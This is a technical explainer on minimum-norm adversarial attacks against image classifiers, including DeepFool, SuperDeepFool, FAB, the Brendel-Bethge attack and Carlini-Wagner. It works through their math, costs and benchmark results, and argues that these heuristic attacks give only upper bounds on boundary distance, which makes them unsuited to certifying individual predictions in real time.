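# Minimal adversarial perturbations: DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and related attacks, and the case against running them on every prediction

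## The closest adversarial example and what it would tell us about a prediction

A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that changes the class a machine-learning classifier assigns to it. Its size is the distance from the input to the classifier's decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the output switches from one class to another. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often images, that an attacker or researcher has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. If engineers knew this distance for each input, they could tell when a small disturbance might change the output of a car's camera system or a medical scanner.

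No general formula gives the distance from an input to a neural network's closest adversarial example, so researchers search for it with iterative algorithms such as DeepFool (2015) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (2016). These algorithms run the network repeatedly on modified copies of the input, so people often object to using them in real-time systems.

### Logits, passes and norms

An image classifier takes a list x of n pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the largest logit is the prediction, k(x). Many networks then apply a softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. This keeps the classes in the same order, so it doesn't change the prediction. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. A digit classifier whose logits are 7.1 for "3", 5.6 for "8"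 and less for everything else predicts "3" with a margin of 1.5.

A forward pass evaluates the network once on an input, and an ordinary prediction takes exactly one. A backward pass computes a gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the rate at which some output of the network (such as a logit or a loss) would change if that pixel changed slightly. Attacks, the algorithms that look for adversarial examples, mostly use gradients to choose how to change the input. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measures an attack's computation as the total of its forward and backward passes. Iterations are a poor unit because one attack may need a single pass of each kind per iteration, while another runs restarts or an inner search for its own settings.

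A perturbation δ is a list of n changes, one per pixel, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), these norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Some papers also use ℓ0, the number of pixels that change, which is 2 here. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, say that no such measure perfectly matches human judgements of similarity. The choice is easier for sensor noise, because a limit on the error in each pixel is an ℓ∞ limit and a limit on the total energy of the noise is an ℓ2 limit.

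### The problem and its first statements

The task is to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to k(x + δ) ≠ k(x).

The boundary distance, d(x), is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction for an input x. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls this distance the robustness of the classifier at x.

A solution always lies on the decision boundary. Suppose some δ moves x strictly inside another class's region. The logits vary continuously, so somewhere on the straight line from x to x + δ the original class ties with a rival, and that point is closer to x than x + δ is. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) gives this argument for two classes. It counts a tie as a change of class because a tied classification should not be trusted.

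The statement above allows any δ, including one that pushes a pixel to −0.2, which no image file can hold. A second version adds the box constraint, 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 for every pixel. A third also requires each pixel to take one of a fixed set of grey levels, such as 256. Each constraint removes candidates, so the constrained distance is at least as large as the unconstrained one. Brau and colleagues drop both constraints, which is safe for their analysis because a radius within which no perturbation changes the prediction also holds for valid images. But if an attack returns a point outside the pixel range, we can't use that point to bound the distance to the nearest valid adversarial image.

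Papers also disagree about which label the adversarial prediction must differ from. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the true label, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the original prediction. The two definitions agree on correctly classified inputs. On a misclassified input, the first gives a distance of zero, while the second still measures how far the input must move to change the prediction. Only the second can be used in a running system, where the true labels are unknown.

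Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first posed the minimum-distance problem for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also introduced the term "adversarial examples". For a chosen target class l, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that x + r is a valid image that the network assigns to l. The smallest of these norms over all wrong classes is d(x). They called the exact computation hard and used an approximation.

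Their experiments also show why adding random noise to an input can't measure d(x). Few directions lead to a nearby error, so a search has to look for them deliberately. On one small network for handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images.

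Later papers often also credit Biggio, Corona and colleagues with this problem, but they posed a different one. Their *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 paper that went online in 2017, studied how an attacker could slip a malicious PDF file past a detector. The attack pushes the detector's score as far as possible towards "legitimate" while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. This is a fixed-radius attack, which looks for any adversarial example within a given distance, whereas a minimum-norm attack looks for the closest. Biggio and colleagues considered an attack that only just crosses the boundary, but rejected it because the defender could thwart it by slightly adjusting the decision threshold. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) similarly describes minimal perturbations as suited to studying a classifier's sensitivity and high-confidence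 attacks as suited to assessing security. Whether a particular prediction would survive a small disturbance is a question about sensitivity, so the minimum-norm form is the relevant one.

### A boundary with a formula

When the boundary is flat, the distance has a closed form. Take two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and let the sign of f(x) determine the class. A perturbation reaches the boundary when w·(x + δ) + b = 0, which is to say w·δ = −f(x). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ in the ℓ2 norm. Any δ that reaches the boundary therefore satisfies ‖δ‖ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖. A perturbation parallel to w attains equality, so

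d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, with the minimiser δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

Geometrically this is the perpendicular from x to the plane.

For example, suppose w = (3, 4), b = −1 and x is the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.8). Then f(x) = 1.8 + 3.2 − 1 = 4 and ‖w‖ = 5, so the distance to the decision boundary is 4/5 = 0.8. The smallest perturbation that reaches it is (−0.48, −0.64), which moves the image to (0.12, 0.16), where f = 0.36 + 0.64 − 1 = 0.

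Other norms need a different divisor. For ℓ∞ it is the ℓ1 norm of w, which gives a distance of 4/7, or about 0.57. For ℓ1 it is the largest weight, which gives 4/4 = 1. The box constraint starts to matter here, because the smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes only the second pixel and lowers it to −0.2. If pixels must stay in range, the second can fall only to 0, so the first must change to make up the remainder, and the distance rises to about 1.07.

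The formula also shows why the margin is a poor stand-in for distance. The distance depends on the gap between two logits divided by how steeply that gap changes with the input. Suppose a linear classifier's largest logit exceeds the second by 1 and the third by 2, and the differences between the corresponding weight vectors have norms 0.5 and 4. The boundary with the second-placed class is then 2 away, but the boundary with the third-placed class is only 0.5 away. A deep network has curved boundaries and a slope that varies with the input, so its logits alone do not indicate the distance unless its designers controlled the slope.

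### Stable is not the same as correct

Suppose an engineer knows that disturbances to a camera image never exceed some size ε. If d(x) is greater than ε, no such disturbance can change the prediction. If d(x) is smaller, at least one can, and *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) points out that the network could then flag its output as unsafe. The system could pass such a case to a slower method or to a person. In practice, the check gives a yes-or-no answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certifying a point as ultimately a comparison with a radius chosen beforehand.

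The check works even though a deployed system receives the input only after the disturbance. If every point within ε of the observed image has the same predicted class, so does the undisturbed image, since it is one of those points.

A large distance to the closest adversarial example protects a prediction from small disturbances, but it doesn't make the prediction right. A classifier may read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the image is so far from the decision boundary that no plausible noise would change the result. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a prediction is confidently wrong, a robustness guarantee only ensures that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require access to the truth at the moment of prediction, and the paper sees no current approach that comes close.

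### Which side of the distance a search can reach

Since d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, any adversarial example gives an upper bound on it. If an attack returns a δ of size 0.8, then d(x) ≤ 0.8. The safety check needs a lower bound, which is what a certificate provides by giving a radius within which the prediction provably cannot change. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) distinguishes the upper bound that attacks supply from the lower bound that security guarantees require.

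Suppose the true distance to the closest adversarial example is 0.4, the largest expected disturbance is 0.5, an attack has found nothing closer than 0.8, and another method has certified that there is no adversarial example within 0.2.

```
0           0.2         0.4   0.5               0.8
|-----------|-----------|-----|-----------------|------>
x           certificate d(x)  ε                 attack
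```

Someone who mistakes the attack's 0.8 for the distance will compare it with ε = 0.5 and pass the prediction as stable, even though a perturbation of size 0.4 flips it. The certificate guarantees stability only up to 0.2, so a system relying on it would correctly flag the prediction. If the true distance were 0.7, the same certificate would be too loose to show that the prediction is stable at ε = 0.5, and the flag would be a false alarm.

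If an attack returns an adversarial example of size 0.45, which is below ε, that is still enough to show that the prediction is unstable. But a heuristic attack, meaning one without a proof that its answer is the closest, cannot show that a prediction is stable.

Failed searches have repeatedly misled researchers. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks against attack, appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and, for every image they tried on the distilled networks, found adversarial examples that earlier attacks had missed. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) trace such episodes to specific faults. Two evaluations stopped a standard fixed-radius attack too early, one after 7 steps and the other after 10. Implementations in four widely used software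 libraries returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had been adversarial. Other searches get stuck in flat regions and fail even with no limit on perturbation size, when an adversarial example certainly exists. The team offers automatic checks for six such faults, but warns that a stronger attack might still succeed even if the checks find nothing.

The flat regions can even be artificial. Goodfellow considers a network with an extra first step that rounds every pixel to one of about 255 levels. The rounding barely changes the network's predictions or its real vulnerability, but it makes the output flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based search has no direction to follow. CLEVER, a method that estimates a lower bound from gradients at randomly sampled points, fails for the same reason and scores the network as highly robust. Goodfellow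 concluded that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Without a proof, a method designed to give a lower bound on d(x) can still return a value above it.

### Testing a model and vouching for a prediction

Most minimum-norm attacks are used for offline evaluation. A researcher takes a finished model and a set of labelled test images, runs one or more attacks on each image, and reports a summary. For example, Scionis and colleagues plot the share of test images that stay correctly classified as the permitted perturbation grows. Because no single image needs an immediate answer, the researcher can run thousands of passes on it, try several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation. If the attacks miss the smallest perturbation, the model looks somewhat more robust than it is, and a stronger attack can correct the estimate later.

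Unlike evaluation on a test set, online certification concerns a single prediction on an unlabelled input, and the system must make a decision based on that prediction before a deadline. A good average over a test set does not help if this input lies close to the decision boundary, and a stronger attack developed next year would come too late to inform the decision.

In their 2023 paper on unitary-gradient networks, Brau and colleagues reject the existing searches for this second purpose because the algorithms need multiple forward and backward steps, which makes them unsuitable for online use. Faster hardware or a more efficient search could in principle solve that problem, but a heuristic attack would still give only an upper bound on d(x), not a lower bound.

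## DeepFool and other attacks that approximate the boundary by a plane

If a decision boundary is flat, a short formula gives the closest point on it. A neural network's boundary is curved, but a plane can approximate it well over a short distance. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2015, computes such a plane, moves the input onto it, and repeats until the prediction changes. It usually needs only two or three rounds. Several later attacks keep this step and try to correct its errors.

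### The algorithm for two classes

Let the sign of a score f(x) decide between two classes. Starting from the input x₀, DeepFool repeats three operations:

1. Compute f and its gradient ∇f at the current point xᵢ, which takes one forward and one backward pass.
2. Replace f near xᵢ with the linear function f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r, where r is a step away from xᵢ. The points where this function is zero form a plane that approximates the decision boundary.
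3. Take the shortest step to that plane, rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².

The loop ends when the sign of f changes. DeepFool then adds up the steps and multiplies the total by 1.02. Without this enlargement, the search often converges to a point on the boundary and never reaches the other side.

The third operation is the formula for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights. This suits the many neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that such networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space. The plane is therefore exact until a step leaves the region where DeepFool computed the gradient.

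### A curved boundary, worked through

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − x₁², whose boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁², and start from (1, 0). There f = −1, and the gradient (−2x₁, 1) equals (−2, 1), which has a squared length of 5. The first step is therefore (−0.4, 0.2). Repeating the calculation gives these points:

| Point | f | Distance from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | −0.16 | 0.447 |
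| (0.521, 0.266) | −0.0062 | 0.547 |
| (0.518, 0.269) | −0.00001 | 0.552 |

The score shrinks very quickly. For this function, the score left after a step is minus the square of the change in x₁, so a change of 0.4 leaves −0.16 and a change of 0.079 leaves −0.0062. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) prove a general version in *SuperDeepFool*. If the gradient changes gradually and never becomes too small, and the boundary is close enough to the input, the size of the remaining score is at most proportional to the square of the last step's length, and DeepFool converges to a point on the boundary.

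In this example the score stays negative at every step, so the search approaches the parabola without crossing it. Multiplying the perturbation by 1.02 moves the end point to (0.509, 0.274), where f is about 0.015, so the class has changed.

The closest point on the parabola is (0.590, 0.348), at a distance of 0.538. DeepFool reaches (0.518, 0.269) instead, so its perturbation is about 2.6% longer than the minimum, or 4.6% longer after the enlargement.

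The shortest route to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, since otherwise a nearby point on the boundary would be closer. DeepFool's perturbation meets the boundary about 15 degrees off the perpendicular. Each step is the shortest from the current point to the current plane, but several such steps in slightly different directions don't add up to the shortest route from the original input. The algorithm stops when it reaches the boundary and doesn't check the angle.

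The same behaviour follows from DeepFool's relation to Newton's method, the standard way to solve an equation f(x) = 0 numerically. With one unknown, Newton's method draws the tangent to f at the current guess and moves to where the tangent is zero. When the unknowns are thousands of pixels, both f(x) = 0 and the tangent equation have infinitely many solutions. At each step, DeepFool moves to the solution of the tangent equation nearest to the current point, which is called the normal flow method. This is a good way to find a solution to f(x) = 0 quickly, but it isn't designed to find the one closest to the starting point.

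Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation, though they believed its results were good approximations. Brau and colleagues objected in 2022 that nobody had bounded DeepFool's error on an individual input. They proposed searching along a single gradient direction instead, because that makes the error easier to analyse.

### More than two classes, and other norms

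With C classes, the original predicted class has a separate boundary with each of the C − 1 others. For each other class k, DeepFool computes gₖ, the logit of class k minus the logit of the original class, and its gradient wₖ. The linearised boundary with class k is then |gₖ| / ‖wₖ‖ away. DeepFool chooses the class k whose linearised boundary is nearest and steps by |gₖ| wₖ / ‖wₖ‖².

The linearised boundaries enclose the current point in a polyhedron, and each step moves the point to the nearest face. DeepFool recomputes the polyhedron after each step, so the class with the nearest boundary can change. The search ends as soon as any other class has the largest logit, even if it isn't the class whose boundary the last step targeted.

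Other norms need only a different step. For an ℓp norm, let q = p/(p − 1). The distance to a linearised boundary becomes |gₖ| / ‖wₖ‖_q, and the step changes pixel j by

|gₖ| · |wₖⱼ|^(q−1) · sign(wₖⱼ) / (‖wₖ‖_q)^q.

For ℓ2, q is 2, which gives the original rule. For ℓ∞, q is 1, so every pixel changes by the same amount, |gₖ| / ‖wₖ‖₁, and the sign of the gradient determines whether each pixel goes up or down.

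### The 2015 experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with two earlier methods. The penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues solves a series of optimisation problems for each image, and the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. They tested on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The sizes below are average ℓ2 perturbations as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm, and the times are for one image.

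| Network | DeepFool | Penalty method | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11, 50 ms | 0.12, over 2 s | 0.39, 10 ms |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20, 110 ms | 0.25, over 4 s | 1.0, 20 ms |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030, 220 ms | 0.039, over 7 s | 0.13, 50 ms |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023, 1,100 ms | 0.024, over 50 s | 0.12, 180 ms |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027, 510 ms | not run | 0.035, 50 ms |
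| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019, 800 ms | not run | 0.047, 80 ms |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 times come from a 2015 MacBook Pro without GPU acceleration, and the ImageNet times come from a GTX 750 Ti, an inexpensive graphics card of the period. They are useful as history, but not as an estimate of how long the algorithm takes today.

DeepFool was at least 30 times faster than the penalty method and found slightly smaller perturbations. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair, because that method used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. An image near the boundary was therefore changed as much as one far away. The gap between these two methods was smaller for ℓ∞ perturbations, but DeepFool's were still about a third to a half the size of the fast gradient sign method's.

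A crude search can also mislead researchers about whether a defence works. The team retrained the Network in Network model on fast-gradient examples and then measured its robustness with both attacks. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

These results show that DeepFool's perturbations were smaller than those of two competing methods available in 2015, but not that they were close to minimal.

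### How many passes DeepFool needs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that DeepFool typically converged in fewer than three iterations, but each iteration needs a gradient for every class. Brau and colleagues put the total at 2CK passes for C classes and K steps, with one forward and one backward pass per class per step and K about 3. That is about 60 passes for ten classes and about 6,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

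An implementation can use far fewer passes than this, because one forward pass produces the logits for every class. Each step then takes one forward pass and C backward passes, so K steps take K(C + 1) passes. A final forward pass confirms that the class has changed. For three steps, the total falls from 60 to 34 passes with ten classes, and from 6,000 to 3,004 with 1,000 classes.

Ignoring most of the classes saves more computation. By default, DeepFool's official code considers only the ten classes with the highest logits, which brings an ImageNet search of three steps down to the same 34 passes. The nearest boundary may belong to a class outside the top ten, since a low logit doesn't guarantee a distant boundary. DeepFool would then still return a valid adversarial example, but it might be further away than necessary.

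Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues (2025), in *Improved DeepFool*, timed the original algorithm with this ten-class limit on an RTX 3070, a consumer graphics card from 2020. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, it needed about 1.9 steps on average, which took 129 ms for images of 64 by 64 pixels and 314 ms for images at roughly ImageNet's usual resolution. On VGG-19, an older network with more than five times as many parameters, the times were 148 ms and 712 ms.

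The same team tried to make DeepFool take fewer steps by borrowing techniques from neural network training, but there was little to gain on the small images with ResNet-50. A version based on Adam, a popular training algorithm, cut the average from 1.87 steps to 1.35 and the time from 129 to 101 ms, but its perturbations were almost five times as large. Shortening each step by a factor of 1.3 made the perturbations 13% smaller but increased the time to 151 ms.

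They also tested a refinement that runs after DeepFool. It moves the end point back and forth along the last step, halving the movement each time, and needs only forward passes, with no new gradients. This reduced the average perturbation by 23% on the small images but by only 2% on the larger ones. About 39 extra rounds raised the times to 339 and 597 ms. They had set an extremely fine stopping tolerance, so a practical version could stop much sooner.

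### SuperDeepFool and the right angle

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, including DeepFool's lead author, examined whether DeepFool's perturbations go past the boundary and, separately, whether they approach it from the wrong direction.

To test for the first, they took DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and scaled them down. A minimal perturbation should stop changing the prediction as soon as it shrinks. Most of DeepFool's still changed it until the scale fell to about 0.9, a larger margin than the deliberate 2% enlargement can explain. The last step often lands well inside the other class's region.

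To test the direction, they measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary, which is 1 for a minimal perturbation. DeepFool scored 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees, and 0.21 on a larger network called WRN-28-10. The errors on these two modern networks are much larger than the 15-degree error on the parabola.

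SuperDeepFool adds a projection to correct the direction. After DeepFool has produced a point x, the new algorithm computes the gradient there and keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to it:

x ← x₀ + [(x − x₀)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²] ∇f(x).

The projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of the angle, so it can only shorten it. The projected point usually falls back into the original class, and DeepFool runs again from there. The two steps alternate until a projected point is adversarial.

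On the parabola, the projection changes DeepFool's perturbation from (−0.482, 0.269) to (−0.384, 0.370). The new point, (0.616, 0.370), is just short of the boundary. One more DeepFool step leads to (0.612, 0.374), which is 0.539 from the start. This single correction reduces the error from 2.6% to 0.3%.

The number of DeepFool steps between projections matters. Repeated projections without a return to the boundary can shrink the perturbation to nothing. In a CIFAR-10 comparison, one DeepFool step per projection gave a median perturbation of 0.13, three gave 0.11, and running DeepFool all the way to the boundary before each projection gave 0.10. Plain DeepFool's median was 0.15. The last variant is the one that the researchers recommend and call SuperDeepFool in their main experiments, which produced these median ℓ2 perturbations and average numbers of gradients per image:

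| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26, 14 gradients | 0.09, 25 gradients |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31, 23 gradients | 0.09, 37 gradients |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, ImageNet | 1.36, 34 gradients | 0.80, 49 gradients |
| Digit classifier trained for robustness, MNIST | 5.31, 43 gradients | 1.37, 52 gradients |

On the ordinary ImageNet network, DeepFool's typical perturbation was more than three times as large as one that a search with 14 more gradients could find. DeepFool's 23 gradients would be consistent with a little over two steps at ten classes per step, which is close to Mikołajczyk and colleagues' step count.

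Overshooting explains only a small part of this difference, and the rest comes from the direction of DeepFool's perturbations. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added a line search that moves DeepFool's result back to the boundary, the perturbations shrank by 15% to 19% on four CIFAR-10 networks. They were still larger than SuperDeepFool's on every network, for example 0.16 against 0.10 on WRN-28-10, even though SuperDeepFool had no line search.

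DeepFool's error also varies too much to correct with a fixed factor. Its median perturbation was 0.40 on a ResNet-18 trained without max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of neighbouring values, and 0.90 on one trained with them, as if the layers had made the network more than twice as robust. SuperDeepFool's median rose only from 0.16 to 0.21. Going by the medians, DeepFool's perturbations were therefore at least 2.5 times too large without the layers and at least 4.3 times too large with them.

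SuperDeepFool doesn't always find the minimum either. Its cosines were 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10, much better than DeepFool's but still equivalent to angles of around 40 degrees. On the robust digit classifier, the ALMA attack found a median perturbation size of 1.26, about 8% below SuperDeepFool's 1.37, but it used 1,000 gradients.

A minimal perturbation always meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, but a right angle does not prove that a perturbation is minimal. Suppose we start from (0, 2), inside the same parabola. The gradient there is (0, 1), so DeepFool moves straight down and reaches the boundary at (0, 0) in one step. This perturbation has length 2 and is perpendicular to the boundary, so SuperDeepFool's projection leaves it unchanged. Yet the points (1.22, 1.5) and (−1.22, 1.5) are also on the parabola, and they are only 1.32 from the starting point.

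### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein's attack, usually called FAB, also starts from DeepFool's linearised boundaries, but it handles pixel limits differently and biases the search toward the original image.

DeepFool projects onto the plane as though pixels could take any value. Implementations then clip out-of-range pixels back to 0 or 1, which moves the point off the plane. In the earlier example with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1, the shortest ℓ1 step took the image from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, −0.2). Clipping the second pixel to 0 leaves a score of 0.8, so the class doesn't change. FAB instead finds the closest point that is both on the plane and within the pixel limits, here (0.33, 0). This takes about as long as sorting the pixels, which is usually negligible compared with a pass through the network. If the plane misses the permitted range, FAB goes to the corner of the range nearest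 to the plane.

To stay near the original image, FAB projects both the current point and the original input onto each plane, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. In the parabola example, projecting the current point (0.6, 0.2) onto the plane that DeepFool computes there gives (0.521, 0.266), as before. Projecting the original input (1, 0) onto the same plane gives (0.587, 0.344), which is within 0.005 of the true closest point on the parabola.

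This works so well here because the plane remains a good approximation near the true solution. In a deep network the plane may be reliable only close to the current point, so FAB gives the second projection a small weight. The weight is the current point's distance to the plane divided by the sum of the two distances. The experiments cap it at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at 0.05 on ImageNet. In the parabola example the weight would be 0.16, so a cap of 0.1 would apply.

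FAB also keeps going after finding an adversarial example. It records the example, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image, and continues from there, following the boundary while looking for closer points. At the end, FAB uses three forward passes to refine the best result along the line to the original image. The user can restart the search from random points near the input, which may lead to a different part of the boundary.

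Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, and they ran 100 iterations. Including the final refinement, one run takes 303 passes and ten runs take 3,030. This count treats the gradients of all the classes as a single backward pass. If an implementation needs a separate backward pass for each of ten classes, one run takes about 1,200 passes.

For problems with many classes, Croce and Hein provide a version that considers only the boundary with one other class, at first the one with the second-highest logit. It needs one gradient per iteration, regardless of the number of classes. Restarts can then try the class with the third-highest logit, the fourth-highest and so on. In a later evaluation, this version almost always did better than the full one on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but almost always did worse on MNIST.

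FAB found smaller perturbations than DeepFool on all six networks in Croce and Hein's MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests. The average ℓ2 size fell from 1.13 to 1.00 on an ordinary MNIST network and from 0.28 to 0.21 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The difference was much larger on an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, where DeepFool's average was 4.95 and FAB's was 1.12.

On that network, at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, DeepFool found no adversarial example for 93.0% of the 500 test images. One run of FAB reduced the figure to 47.0%, ten runs to 20.6% and a hundred runs to 12.2%. A safety check that relied on DeepFool's distances would therefore have wrongly passed at least 80% of the 500 predictions as stable. FAB was still finding new adversarial examples between the tenth run and the hundredth, so there is no reason to think that the remaining 12.2% were all safe.

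Methods that use these planes have an advantage over many other gradient-based attacks when a network's logits are very large. The step depends on the logit gap divided by its gradient, so multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change it. A standard fixed-radius attack uses the gradient of the training loss, which can round to zero in such a network. Croce and Hein found that a fixed-radius attack left a defended CIFAR-10 model with an apparent accuracy of 90.2%, which fell to 12.9% when they divided the logits by a million and to 2.5% when they also enlarged the step. FAB reduced the accuracy to 0.3% without any adjustment.

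It isn't clear how much of FAB's computation is necessary. On the ordinary ImageNet network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found a median perturbation of 0.10 for FAB with 900 gradients, compared with 0.09 for SuperDeepFool with 37. But their gradient counts for FAB are inconsistent. They list 10,000 gradients for 1,000 iterations on MNIST, which is one per class in each iteration, but only 100 gradients for at least 100 iterations on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. Each team was also testing its own attack against a competitor's, so independent benchmarks with equal budgets are a better guide to the ranking.

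### Approaching the boundary from the other side

DeepFool, SuperDeepFool and the first run of FAB all start from the original image. If the network's output is nearly flat there, the first gradient may point in a useless direction. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by starting from an image the network already assigns to another class. It is usually called the Brendel-Bethge attack, after the paper's first and last authors.

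In the experiments, the attack started from the nearest image in the dataset with a different prediction. It first searches for the boundary on the straight line between that image and the original. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change of class, and repeats this up to ten times. Each test takes one forward pass.

From then on, the attack moves along the boundary towards the original image. At each step it computes the gradient of the gap between the original class and its strongest rival, which gives the local plane. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the point that is as close as possible to the original image, subject to three conditions:

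- the point lies on the local plane
- every pixel stays within its permitted range
- the step is no longer than a set limit, called the trust region, because the plane is only accurate nearby

Solving the optimisation problem adds little to the running time because it doesn't involve the network and the researchers wrote fast solvers for it. The attack uses only the strongest rival class, so it needs one backward pass per step regardless of the number of classes.

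Brendel and colleagues compared the new attack with the Carlini-Wagner attack on six networks. The new attack's median ℓ2 perturbation was smaller on all six, but often only slightly. It was 0.13 against 0.14 on an ordinary ResNet-50, and 0.72 against 0.75 on a robust CIFAR-10 network. The largest improvement was on an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, where the median fell from 3.24 to 1.15. Networks like this often have misleading gradients away from the boundary, and the new attack spends almost all of its time near the boundary.

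It was also fast. Its ℓ2 version generally came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries to the network, whereas Carlini-Wagner often needed several hundred iterations. Even if every query included a gradient, 20 queries would take 40 passes, about as many as DeepFool needs with its ten-class limit.

A single run on a new image would probably do somewhat worse than the plotted results. For every query budget, the researchers plotted the result with the settings that worked best on that network, and they ran each attack five times per image. With one setting and one run, performance dropped by 15% to 19%. The setting matters little, since changing the trust region by a factor of 100 in either direction reduced performance by less than 15%. Most of the loss came from using only one run, because the point the attack reaches on the boundary depends on where it starts.

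## Carlini-Wagner and the attacks that trade distance against misclassification

DeepFool and similar attacks approximate the decision boundary by a plane and step onto it. A second family of attacks treats the search as an optimisation problem with two competing goals, a short perturbation and a wrong prediction, and takes many small gradient steps towards both. The balance between the goals is hard to set. The Carlini-Wagner attack sets it by trial and error, and its usual schedule allows up to 180,000 passes for one image. Later attacks adjust the balance as they run, and some use only 200 passes.

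### The penalty method

The condition that the prediction must change either holds or fails, so it has no gradient for an optimiser to follow. The penalty method replaces the condition with a cost that falls as misclassification gets closer. Szegedy and colleagues minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1,

where the loss is small when the network assigns x + r to the target class l. They repeated the optimisation with different values of c. The weight c multiplies the distance here, so the best value is the largest one that still produces class l. (The paper asks for the smallest, which would suit a weight on the loss.) The method would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not.

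Carlini and Wagner put the weight on the other term. They minimise

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is zero or less exactly when the network predicts the target class.

The linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 shows the effect of c. The image (0.6, 0.8) has a score of 4 and lies 0.8 from the boundary. Moving it a distance s straight towards the boundary lowers the score to 4 − 5s, so the objective is s² + c · max(4 − 5s, 0). For c up to 0.32, the minimum is at s = 2.5c. With c = 0.1, the optimiser stops at s = 0.25, short of the boundary, and finds no adversarial example. The minimum reaches the boundary at c = 0.32 and stays there for larger c, because the penalty is zero once s reaches 0.8.

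For a linear classifier, the smallest c that works is 2d(x)/‖w‖. It depends on the unknown distance and on the slope of the score, so no single value suits every image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

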